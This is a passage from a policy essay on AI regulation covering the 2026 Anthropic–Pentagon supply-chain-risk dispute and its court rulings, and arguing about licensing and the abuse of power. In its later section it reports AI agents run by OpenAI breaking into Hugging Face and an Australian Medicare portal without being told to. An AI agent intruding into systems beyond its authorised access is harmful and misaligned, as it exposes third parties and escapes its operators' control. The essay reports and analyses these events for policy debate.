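Critics who fear that governments will misuse new powers can point to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with it.

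The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling of 27 August permanently blocked the first designation and the order to contractors. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, among other things. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises her finding as unconstitutional retaliation against a company that had spoken out publicly.

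On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government didn't have to show that the company meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought the law required this.

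Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials argued in a supporting brief that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the department, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full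 court will probably grant one because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The department has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. In an interview on 20 November, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that weapons developers are part of its supply chain and that it can't depend on software whose terms forbid weapons work (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). A buyer may choose another supplier, but Hegseth went much further by ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

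If officials will use a procurement law against a company that sets limits on its product, they might also refuse it a licence. A licensing power would also outlast the people who created it. If each of the next five presidents had an independent one-in-ten chance of abusing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41 per cent.

Advocates of regulation can reply that all of this happened without an AI law, because officials used powers that Congress had created for other purposes. Refusing to pass a licensing statute wouldn't take those powers away. A law that listed the grounds for blocking a model and required officials to publish their reasons and courts to examine the evidence themselves would be harder to abuse than a vague national security power. That is a good reply to someone who opposes every AI law, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that legislators can't rely on judges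 to supply these limits.

The objection about who gains holds up better than the other two. It is strongest against emergency powers and broad discretion to block releases, and weakest against duties to publish. But companies that fear the government may still be less open. A developer that has seen a rival's warnings about AI quoted against that rival in court has a reason to say less about what its own models can do.

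### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their second objection concerns a hypothetical company that builds a useful tool and a criminal who misuses it. In the July break-in, however, OpenAI was running the agents itself. A law requiring developers to secure their tests would respond to harm that has already happened and would burden the companies responsible for that harm. Such a law, passed by a legislature in the usual way, would have none of the three features of extraordinary intervention.

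The demand for evidence of a systemic problem is also a much weaker objection for this kind of harm now that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Someone who believes in permissionless innovation could now see a compelling case for rules on testing agents without seeing a compelling case for licensing models.

Ferguson draws a different conclusion. In late September he said that agents don't "break loose" with desires of their own, that audit trails had shown them carrying out instructions, and that developers should be liable for what their tools do (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*). He suggested that his agency's existing power to act against companies that hide data breaches might cover AI developers too. His account of the facts is too simple, because nobody had told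 OpenAI's agent to break into the Australian Medicare portal. But developers can be liable whether or not an agent was following instructions, and a company that can't predict what its agents will do has more reason to contain them. Enforcing existing law would also be quicker than passing a new law, though enforcement mostly comes after the damage.

The incidents are mixed evidence for resilience. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the Australian agency might never have noticed its intruder, and most organisations are probably more like the agency than like a technology company.

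The other objections are as strong as before. The break-ins are not evidence that a licensing agency would have prevented them. The incidents add almost nothing to the evidence on biological weapons. They also do not change what a dominant company would gain from costly rules, or what a rival country would gain if the United States stopped alone. They may make abuse of power more likely, because a president can more easily justify an emergency order to a frightened public.
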